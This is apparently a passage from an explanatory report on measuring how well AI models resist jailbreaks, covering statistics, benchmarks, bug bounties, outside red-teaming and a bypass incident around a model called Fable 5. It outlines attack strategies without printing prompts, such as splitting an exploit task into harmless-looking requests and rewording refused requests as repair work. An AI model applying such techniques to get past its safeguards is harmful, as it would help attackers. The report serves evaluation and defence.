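Some of the differences come from how often the models replied. In the TAP and PAP tests, Fable 5 returned an empty reply to about 44% of attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1 and 9% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, TAP's success rates are much closer, at 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. PAP's rates still show a gap, at 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5% in the same order. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under TAP comes largely from refusing more often.

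This helps to diagnose why a model resists, but an attacker who gets no reply has still failed, so the raw rate is the better measure of protection. Franco tested no harmless look-alikes, so the study can't show how the protection affects legitimate users, and a model that so often returns nothing may do the same to them. Franco also didn't separate refusals by the model from blocks by a classifier in front of it. The study didn't model production safeguards such as output filters and monitoring, which would make real attacks succeed less often.

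The ranking of the two weaker models also depends on the panel's rule. If one vote out of five were enough to count an attempt as successful, Opus 4.8 would be slightly easier to jailbreak than Fable 5.1, at 10.39% against 9.91%. If the vote had to be unanimous, Fable 5.1 would be easier, at 4.11% against 1.37%. Fable 5 is the hardest to jailbreak under every rule.

The three models have different weak spots, which matters more for anyone fixing them. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 45.6% of the time in the psychological manipulation category. Opus 4.8 was weakest on phishing and ransomware, at 26.7%, where both Fable models were close to zero. Fable 5 was the worst of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%, despite its low average attack success rate.

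### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a test makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

If 300 attempts produce no bypass, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one bypass more than 95% of the time. For n attempts with no bypass, the bound is roughly 3/n, so 30 attempts give a bound of about 10% and 3,000 give about 0.1%.

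If the bypass rate is at the 1% bound, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 63% (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63). To cut that chance to 5%, the rate per attempt would have to be about 0.05%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take roughly 5,800 attempts without a single bypass, which is a strong argument for automating the work.

Real attempts are seldom independent. Some requests are easy to get answered and others nearly impossible, and a method that has failed on a request will often fail on it again. The next table shows three hypothetical systems, each with an attack success rate of 1%. For each system, it gives the chance that an attacker who picks one request at random gets it answered within 100 attempts.

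| How the successes are spread | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance on every attempt | 63% |
| A tenth of the requests have a 10% chance, the rest none | 10% |
| One request in a hundred always works, the rest never | 1% |

Correlation between attempts therefore helps the defender when an attacker wants one particular answer and keeps using one method. Switching methods makes the attempts less correlated, which removes much of the defender's advantage. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than even the first row shows, because the chance of success rises over successive attempts.

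For the tester, correlation makes clean results less convincing. Ten runs of each of 30 requests are 300 attempts, but if the runs of a request always turned out the same way, the tester would have only 30 independent results, and the upper bound would be about 10%. For cases in between, statisticians use an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of attempts, m is the number of runs per request, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same request, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With n = 300, m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample is about 55 and the bound rises to about 5%. Testers can't estimate ρ from a test with no bypasses, so they have to take it from earlier tests or assume the worst case, ρ = 1. For a fixed budget, testing more requests with fewer runs each usually gives a tighter bound on the average rate. Testers still need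 repeated runs to find out how quickly a persistent attacker would succeed.

A report should therefore give both the success rate per attempt and the share of requests that the attacks unblocked at least once within a stated number of attempts. OpenAI does something similar in its multi-turn tests of Astra. The model passes at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, and OpenAI plots the pass rate against n. Readers can then look up the pass rate for the number of attempts a plausible attacker could make.

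Gray Swan instead leads with the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For requests about chemical weapons, this was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026. If 50 attempts were independent, the chances of at least one break would be about 51% and 95%. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, so these figures are only illustrative. But iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which is based on TechCrunch's reporting, notes that the tracker's results show chemical and biological safeguards weakening under sustained pressure.

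The false positive rate needs a confidence interval too. If a system blocks 20 of 1,000 harmless prompts that resemble attacks, the estimated rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 1.2% to 3.1%. The rate for ordinary users should be much lower, since few of their requests resemble attacks.

### The MLCommons benchmark

A high attack success rate can mean that the attacks are good or that the model answers harmful requests anyway. MLCommons, an industry association that develops shared benchmarks, tries to separate these in a draft jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5. As Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe it, the tester sends the same kinds of harmful request with and without publicly known attacks and compares the shares of safe answers:

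Resilience Gap = safe rate without attack − safe rate under attack

The same evaluator grades both sets of answers on the same five-tier scale, so a change of grader can't cause the difference. The text requests come from MLCommons' existing safety benchmark, which covers hazards such as violent crime, indiscriminate weapons and privacy violations. They are written in the voices of naive and knowledgeable users. A less developed second part of the benchmark uses images with text.

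The gap between a model's grades with and without attacks is useful, but it shouldn't be reported without the grades themselves. In an invented example, model A gives safe answers 99% of the time without attacks and 90% with them, while model B drops from 70% to 66%. B has the smaller gap, 4 points against 9, but gives unsafe answers far more often in both conditions. Goel and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting both grades along with the gap.

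The text requests came from the safety benchmark's practice set, which developers can use while building a model, and not from its hidden official set. A high score could partly reflect familiarity with the requests. The benchmark's evaluator was also tuned to avoid calling a harmful answer safe, which tends to make it flag more safe answers as harmful. Version 0.5 was meant to test the method. It covered only open-weight models, which anyone can download, and MLCommons kept their names out of the results, so nobody can use the results to choose between commercial models. MLCommons planned a full version for early 2026.

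### What the developers' own tables measure

OpenAI's fixed jailbreak set for Astra covers biology, violence and cybersecurity. The company reports the share of attacks that the model refused, with 95% confidence intervals, and grades the multi-turn tests by whether an answer could meaningfully help with the harmful request. Based on the refusal rates given earlier, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the cybersecurity attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 41%, nearly a fivefold reduction. The results probably overstate Astra's resistance, because the prompts were written to defeat older models. In OpenAI's separate tests, Astra also refused fewer sensitive but legitimate requests than its predecessors did, so a general increase in refusals can't explain the improvement.

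A new OpenAI model isn't guaranteed to resist jailbreaks better than the last one either. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported some regressions in jailbreak resistance in its later safety report and had adjusted the boundaries of what the model refuses. When those boundaries change, testers should regrade the old answers under the new rules before comparing the two models.

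Anthropic's standard tables mostly cover harmful requests made without a jailbreak, and scores on these requests have been near 100% for some time. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of prohibited requests, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. When scores are this high, the failure rate is easier to interpret, and it fell by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%. Anthropic reports refusals of benign requests in a separate table.

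In its July 2026 system card for Opus 5, Anthropic again reported high harmless response rates for single requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Results over several turns were in line with Opus 4.8. The model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety rules, than through the API without a system prompt. A company that builds a product on the API without adding such rules should not expect the claude.ai results.

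A model that scores well on plain requests can still fail under attack. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Opus 4.8 generally did as well as or better than Opus 4.7 in areas that included harmful requests and child safety. Franco's tree search later succeeded on 18.6% of child-safety intents against Opus 4.8. Both results can be true because Anthropic was comparing the model with its predecessor, while Franco was trying to jailbreak it.

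Google's tables give less information. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, a model card, reports the results of automated safety evaluations as increases or decreases relative to another model, and states that these results don't come from human evaluation or red-teaming. The changes show whether the model improved, but not how often it fails. A drop of two percentage points in the failure rate could be from 3% to 1% or from 40% to 38%.

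Outside tests can supply the missing level. FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 at under $300 each, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Franco's programs nevertheless obtained 620 confirmed harmful answers from Fable 5. The most likely explanation is that FAR.AI looked for reliable help in three dangerous fields, while Franco counted any single success across 55 subjects, many of them much less heavily guarded.

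## Putting human attackers and outside testers to work

Programs can send far more attacks than people can, but people are better at choosing them. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's comparison of four developers, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, such as role-play settings and text encodings. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. The researchers called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one field. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks and 385 of the expert's were universal, so the expert's were about 12 times as likely to be universal. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 and 231, which made the expert's about 26 times as likely.

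The expert's attacks mostly exploited the same weaknesses more effectively. Success rates for the two sets of attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93 across models and fields, and neither set contained a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But all these attacks were fixed in advance. A person who can watch the replies and spend days inventing new attacks has a better chance against a strong system.

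People also find faults that nobody thought to write a test for. While building and red-teaming their classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks even if the classifier was sound. They warn that developers who rely only on artificial tests can fit their safeguards to a limited set of cases.

### Setting up the exercise

The bounty behind Constitutional Classifiers++ is a well-documented human red-teaming exercise. Participants got eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and API access so they could attack the guarded model with their own programs. Each participant looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all eight questions, and reported how long it took to develop.

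To grade the answers, Cunningham and colleagues had a model without safeguards answer the questions and turned its answers into checklists of key information. A jailbroken answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the unguarded model's. Many jailbreaks produce garbled answers, and those missing most of the detail fail this test. An attack that passed on more than five of the eight questions counted as a "high-risk vulnerability".

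The top reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000 across campaigns. In the later campaigns, Anthropic paid more for attacks that worked on every question than for those that worked on only a few. It also multiplied the reward by 1.05 for each additional answer with at least 75% of the unguarded model's detail. These rules direct effort towards the jailbreaks Anthropic fears most. But someone who can unblock only two questions has little reason to report the attack, so a bounty like this is poor evidence about narrow jailbreaks.

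In the later campaigns, participants also received practice questions with their checklists, and the quality of submissions improved. Free access to a strong model attracts people who want it for purposes other than jailbreaking, so Cunningham and colleagues counted attempts only from users whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. Counting ordinary use as attempts would have made the safeguards look stronger.

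A bounty that pays only for success can also run out of attackers. Anthropic's private bounty for Fable 5 proved so difficult that the company continued it as hourly-paid work to keep people engaged. This was sensible because people who expect to win nothing stop trying, and a bounty without attackers won't find jailbreaks even if they exist.

The developer should set the stopping point for testing before it sees any results. If it can stop whenever the results look good, the number of hours means little. For Fable 5, Anthropic expected its cybersecurity classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". A 20-hour test can show that safeguards fall short of that standard, but not that they meet it. Testing should also continue after the first jailbreak, since the developer needs to know whether the next one is easier to find.

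### What counts as universal

The main result of many of these exercises is "no universal jailbreak", and what that means depends on how many questions an attack must pass on. Cunningham and colleagues' working definition requires only a majority, but when they report that nobody found a universal jailbreak of their final system, they mean that no attack passed on all eight questions. Participants did find one high-risk vulnerability, which must have passed on six or seven and would probably count as a universal jailbreak under the majority definition.

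FAR.AI's threshold of more than 75% falls in between. An attack that succeeded on six of eight questions would just miss it, and one that succeeded on seven would clear it. Anthropic's definition for Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards is looser and covers a jailbreak that unblocks "most or all cyber tasks". Two results are best compared by the share of target questions answered, which doesn't depend on anyone's definition of the word.

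### Measuring the effort

Cunningham and colleagues ran the bounty on four successive designs.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Attacks that passed on all eight questions | Reported time to develop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 | 27 hours on average for those four |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 | 100 hours for that one |
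| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 | 33 hours on average for all five |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 | 30 hours |

The best-known figure is the team's estimate, based on activity logs, that participants spent 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They made about 114 attempts per hour, so programs presumably sent many of them. An hour of running a script counts the same in the total as an hour of typing prompts by hand, even though a script can send far more prompts.

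The time it takes to find a bypass is easier to relate to a real attacker's effort. But these times are self-reported, and the averages include only people who succeeded, so someone who gave up after 200 hours isn't counted. The shortest time also tends to fall as more people take part, even if the safeguards stay the same.

Cunningham and colleagues prefer the number of vulnerabilities per thousand attempts because it depends less on how much red-teaming each system received. But the counts are tiny. With one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the rate for the oldest design. The three newer designs together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest. If all the designs were equally robust, chance would favour the newer ones by that much about one time in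 twenty. These results are moderate evidence that the newer designs are better, but hardly any evidence that the final one is better than the cascade before it. The team also changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions before testing the last two designs.

Bounty participants found no universal jailbreaks of the two-stage cascade in more than half a million attempts, but expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find some, using automated tools and substantial effort.

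### Before the release of Fable 5

Anthropic tested Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards more broadly, using several kinds of attacker. Most of the testers worked on a set of realistic hacking tasks that Anthropic wrote, such as exploiting software flaws and building ransomware. Anthropic chose tasks that its earlier Opus 4.6 and 4.7 models could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of ability. Anthropic reports the following results in the model's system card.

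| Attacker | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty, run with Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, on the order of 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks |
| Private bounty, run with Gray Swan | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
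| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five more on another | A working Firefox exploit and narrow jailbreaks on simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not given | No task completed, but inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
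| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's final safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful single request answered |
| AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | A jailbreak for single requests, partly extended to longer tasks |

The results in the last two rows probably differ because developers train against attacks that are already public. The unnamed partner got nothing out of Fable 5 with 30 published jailbreaks, while AISI developed a jailbreak for single hacking questions within a few hours. A test that uses only published attacks mostly measures how well the developer has kept up with them.

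AISI then spent about two more days extending its jailbreak to longer tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps. AISI sometimes got the model through several malicious steps but couldn't reliably get it to complete a whole task, and was still modifying the attack when Anthropic released the model. AISI cautioned that it had little time and had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test, so the hours it spent don't measure how Fable 5 compares with other models.

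Anthropic expected the safeguards to last several days. They held against complete hacking operations for as long as AISI had been testing, but lasted only a few hours for single questions. Anthropic describes jailbreaking the safeguards as "extremely difficult, though not impossible", which fits the bounty results much better than AISI's results.

The bounty results are also weaker than they look. Participants had no API access, so unlike ordinary API customers, they couldn't run heavily automated attacks or return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. In their safety case, Clymer and colleagues require testers to have at least as much access as the attackers they stand in for. The public bounty also tested a different model, with a probe trained on that model's activations, and Anthropic's identity checks limited the number of people in the private bounty. Anthropic acknowledges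 all these limits.

Its automated attacker, which was built on a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7 and could rewind, completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, each with its default safeguards, but only 5% against Fable 5. This is probably the best evidence that the new safeguards made a large difference, because the same attacker tried the same tasks on each model. The comparison doesn't show how well the safeguards would resist new attack ideas, and outsiders reported further jailbreaks within weeks of the release.

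### Fable 5.1 and the divided task

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic repeated the automated test with some new tasks and eight runs per model, and found the model about as robust as Fable 5. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that could serve as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful information on two of the dual-use ones. It also tried 24 scenarios involving code with known flaws and obtained no working exploit. In its account of this robustness testing, Anthropic mentions neither a bounty nor a test by AISI, so it describes less open-ended outside testing than it did for Fable 5.

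The most informative results came from Trajectory Labs, which spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. Each task required reproducing an exploit for a publicly documented flaw. The testers reported 11 possible breaks across four tasks. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that its policy allowed what Fable 5.1 did in all 11. In one, the model only found and patched a flaw. In the other ten, the testers divided the task into requests that were each defensive or educational and never told the model their objective. When they stated it, the safeguards blocked the request.

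Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got one by using a second, less capable model. In three, the weaker model assembled the exploit from material that Fable 5.1 had written. In the fourth, Fable 5.1 wrote several components in separate conversations and ran the script that combined them, and the weaker model wrote the part that aimed the attack at its target.

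Anthropic has a reasonable case that none of this was a jailbreak. A safeguard that refused to explain a class of software flaws or write a small utility would block a lot of honest work. But four sessions ended with an exploit, which is what an attacker wants, so it matters how much Fable 5.1 contributed. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do as well on their own, but it doesn't report having tried. It could test this by giving a weaker model the same four tasks and the same human help, without Fable 5.1. If the weaker model failed, that would show that Fable 5.1 had given the attacker real help, even though it followed its policy throughout.

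Disputes like this are predictable when testers work for the developer, because the developer decides which of their findings count. The two sides could agree beforehand on the rules for divided tasks, or let a third party judge the contested transcripts.

### Other subjects and other developers

All these results for Fable 5 and 5.1 concern hacking, so they are weak evidence of how the models handle other subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's red-teaming, Davies (2025) reported that AISI needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for a narrow category of biological misuse, but about ten minutes to jailbreak the same model for other harmful requests.

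Davies says the thirtyfold difference exists because companies invest in protecting a small set of dangerous subjects. This explains why a system card can accurately show that a model is very robust while people post genuine examples of its offensive output online soon after release. Fable 5's weakness on misinformation in Franco's study fits this pattern.

Davies also found large differences between developers, with jailbreak times ranging from about 30 minutes for some companies' models to five hours for others. AISI compared two models released six months apart. It jailbroke the first in about ten minutes, using a public attack it already knew, but the second took more than seven hours. More capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak. A summary of the talk gives an R² of 0.097, so scores on a capability test accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. AISI had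 still jailbroken every model it tried. Davies called time a "pretty rough metric", and these times are from 2025, so the differences between models are more useful than the exact times.

FAR.AI's comparison from July 2026 also shows that robustness can vary by subject within one company's models. Ten of the expert's attacks worked as universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3, and none did on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, so xAI seems to have fixed little outside biology.

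FAR.AI converts its results into the cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search, which was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI reports only that the cost for them is more than $14,000. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that these are costs for someone who already has FAR.AI's tools, not market prices, and that a clean result is "not a certificate of safety". The study also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which Timm and colleagues say can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

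The counts of universal jailbreaks are more likely to be too low than too high. FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 attempts by hand and found that the automated graders had missed 23.6% of the real successes but had counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes. In biology, the graders missed a third of the successes. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fall short of the 75% threshold. The misses probably cluster among the weaker answers, so the effect should be smaller, but a count of zero in biology should still be treated with some caution.

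Google DeepMind objected to the comparison on other grounds. Rohin Shah, one of its safety directors, replied that the results weren't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because not all jailbreaks are equally severe. He has a point, since FAR.AI picked requests whose purpose was clearly malicious, not those that would do the most damage, and the specialists who reviewed them partly disagreed about the chemistry and explosives requests. The number of universal jailbreaks therefore doesn't measure how much harm they would allow. But in those two fields, all the models rated almost every request as harmful and refused almost every one when it came without a jailbreak, so Gemini's safeguards were failing on requests it normally declines.

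Outsiders have tested OpenAI's models as well. Davies described AISI working with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, finding and reporting attacks and helping to fix them. FAR.AI also red-teamed GPT-5. According to its post *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, that work and a benchmark of how readily models try to persuade people of harmful things led to fixes at OpenAI and Google. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it works with various external testers. That credit is for allowing outside testing and doesn't show how well the models resisted attacks.

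A developer can also do well against one kind of attack and badly against another. In Gray Swan's tracker, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant model to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model is processing. According to iAfrica, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. Gemini 4 Argon is newer than the model FAR.AI tested, so Google may have improved in general, but a prompt injection score doesn't show whether it has.

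Davies saw much less progress on models with downloadable weights, because an attacker who can change the weights can remove the safeguards altogether. The developer also can't patch copies that people already have, as FAR.AI notes in *Security Stress Test*, which covers DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### What "none found in N hours" means

The rule used earlier for automated tests with no successful attacks also applies to hours of attack, if every hour has the same small chance of producing a jailbreak. With no success in N hours, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/N per hour. No attack on the final Constitutional Classifiers++ system succeeded on all eight questions in 1,736 hours, so the bound is about one such attack per 580 hours. If 1,000 people each spent ten hours attacking the system after release (invented figures), they could find up to 17 such attacks without contradicting the test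 result.

The assumption that all hours are equal is also badly wrong. AISI achieved more in its first few hours against Fable 5 than 10a Labs did in 20 hours against a similar system, though the two were working on different tasks. A tester's hours also build on each other. The only attack that passed on all eight questions against the exchange classifier took its inventor 100 hours, and a hundred people working for an hour each might never find it.

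Counting people is more useful. Suppose 30 red-teamers, all as skilled as the attacker in the developer's written requirement, each work separately for 40 hours and none succeeds (again, invented figures). The 95% upper bound on the share of such attackers who would succeed in that time is about 10%. That is close to the input required for the uplift model, which depends on how many attackers give up before they succeed. To calculate this bound, a reader has to know how many people took part, how long each worked and how skilled they were. Cunningham and colleagues report the total hours, and Anthropic gives a rough total for the public Fable 5 bounty, but neither says how those hours were divided among the participants.

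## Confirming a reported bypass and judging its severity

Once a model is public, people the developer didn't hire start reporting jailbreaks. The developer has to find out whether each reported bypass happened, why the safeguards didn't stop it and how much harm it could do. Anthropic had to do this for Fable 5 within days of its release, while the US government was deciding whether the model could stay on the market.

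### From release to redeployment

Anthropic released Fable 5 together with a less restricted version, Mythos 5, which it offered only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 in its first days and found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
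| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly describes the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic switches off both models |
| June 26 | The department lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The department withdraws the controls on both models |
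| July 1 | Anthropic brings Fable 5 back with a new classifier |

The June 12 directive was an "is-informed" letter, in which the department tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the use of such controls on AI models unprecedented. The government counts giving a foreign national access to the technology as an export, even if that person lives in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut out everyone.

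Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives differing accounts of that Friday from the two sides. An official says the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company says Anthropic got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified national security threat. The letter arrived shortly after 5 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

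### Collecting reports

A developer can learn of a bypass from a bounty, an open reporting form, its own monitoring, a business partner or a post on social media. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic about a bypass directly, but that officials heard about the finding before the two companies had agreed on how serious it was.

Anthropic's year-round paid bounty, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, gives accepted participants free access to a test version with the same classifiers as the company's newest model. Their findings are easier to reproduce because everyone knows which safeguards were running. Anthropic's ordinary security bounty excludes jailbreaks, so people who find one are asked to email the company with enough detail to replicate the problem. After the June incident, Anthropic added a separate programme for hacking-related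 jailbreaks of Fable 5 and said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

Developers' rules for reporting jailbreaks differ a lot. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, point out that Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks require a non-disclosure agreement, which can cover a jailbreak even after the developer has fixed it. Anthropic's new cybersecurity programme pays nothing, but anyone can submit a finding without such an agreement, tell other affected developers and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI in October 2025, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only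 an automated reply.

These rules also affect later tests, because a developer can't build a test task from a bypass that nobody reported. A researcher bound to secrecy may be unable to warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them and notify every affected company at once. They compare it to a US centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988.

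A useful report includes the whole conversation, the date, the product and settings, and the number of attempts that failed. A report on Fable 5 should also include whether the user saw a notice that a weaker model had taken over. Screenshots of the most alarming answers usually lack most of this information.

### Reproducing the report

The tester then sends the same input to the same model, with the safeguards that were running on the day of the report. If the developer has changed a classifier since then, it needs to have kept the old version. Otherwise a failed replay could mean that the report was false or that somebody has already fixed the problem.

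One replay isn't enough to check a reported bypass, since results vary from run to run. Suppose a technique works 10% of the time. A tester who replays it ten times has a 35% chance of never seeing it work (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). It takes 29 replays to bring that chance below 5%. The tester also has to check that the model's answer is correct, for example by running any code it contains in an isolated environment.

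Amazon hasn't published its paper, so the most detailed description comes from Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic asked to review it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. They then reworded the request as ordinary repair work. It took them several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

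The planted flaws matter because a model could have reproduced the known ones from its training data. But it isn't clear how hard any of them were to find.

Anthropic's account changed as it learned more. On the day of the directive, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had seen the technique identify "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. By June 30, after going through the report with Amazon and the government, Anthropic added that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

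That one case is the hardest to dismiss because, under Anthropic's cybersecurity categories, writing exploits is high-risk and Fable 5 should block it whether or not other models can do it. Anthropic nevertheless describes the whole finding as routine defensive work inside the safety margin. Moussouris goes further and says the finding wasn't a bypass, because defenders need a model that can repair code and test the repair.

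They may all be describing the same code. A script that checks a security patch often has to attempt the attack, so an attacker can use a defender's test as the start of an exploit. Its category depends on how complete the attack is and whether it would work on a real target. Based on the published facts, Amazon's finding counts as a bypass incident because the safeguards let through something Anthropic had set them to block, though it is probably a minor one.

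### Claims that nobody has confirmed

Other claims about Fable 5 spread quickly that month with much less evidence. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker with a long record of breaking new models, said he had used several AI agents to bypass the model's restrictions on hacking and chemistry questions. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* describes the public evidence as disputed. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, nonetheless states as fact that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks.

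Pliny may well have succeeded at something, given that record. To confirm it, a tester would need the full conversations, proof that Fable 5, not the fallback model, wrote the answers, and a specialist's opinion on whether the answers were correct. Pliny also posted what he said was the model's system prompt. Even if the prompt is genuine, revealing it isn't a bypass of the hacking safeguards, since Anthropic doesn't try to keep its system prompts secret.

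Axios' sources say at least five other companies also called officials about Fable 5 on June 11 and 12. Nobody has published what those companies found, or whether they found anything independently of Amazon.

The news site Semafor reported that officials also suspected a China-linked group, but later summaries of its story disagree about what the group was suspected of doing. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* says the group was suspected of using the same jailbreak as Amazon. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) says it was suspected of gaining access to Mythos, which wouldn't require a jailbreak. Anthropic replied that the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the bypass. A developer shouldn't count any of these claims as confirmed incidents,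 but should keep a record of them in case someone supplies the missing evidence later.

### Finding the layer that failed

If Fable 5 answers a request it should have blocked, the model didn't refuse and the classifiers didn't stop the answer. The tester can examine each failure separately by checking the classifier scores in the logs and by sending the request to the model with its classifiers off. The table lists common results.

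| What the tester finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The classifier's score was just below the blocking threshold | The safety margin is too narrow for this kind of request |
| The classifier gave a plainly harmful exchange a low score | Its training examples don't cover this kind of attack |
| The classifier raised an alarm, but the user still got the answer | A bug in the surrounding software |
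| The weaker fallback model wrote the answer | The main model's safeguards worked |
| The user had an exemption for trusted customers | The access controls failed, or the user had permission |
| The written policy allows the answer | There was no bypass, though the policy may need changing |

In the Amazon case, Fable 5 refused a direct request and answered a reworded one. Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris says whether the first refusal came from the model or from a classifier. Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, presumably because it considered the classifier layer the easiest to fix.

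Diagnosis is difficult here because an honest programmer and an attacker could send exactly the same request, and a classifier can't tell them apart. Moussouris therefore argued that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse at defence. The later fix partly supports her argument, because it blocks the technique but also blocks harmless coding requests more often, which she complained about in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*.

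### Searching the logs

Once the developer knows what the attack looks like, it can search past traffic for other people who used it. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 conversations for 30 days partly for this reason. The developer may also find details missing from the report, or learn that dozens of accounts found the same trick before anyone reported it.

Anthropic admits that the policy has "real costs" with customers. A company working on confidential code or medical records may not want every conversation kept for a month, and stored data can leak. Anthropic later loosened the rule for some business customers, so it may depend on them to search their own copies of the conversations.

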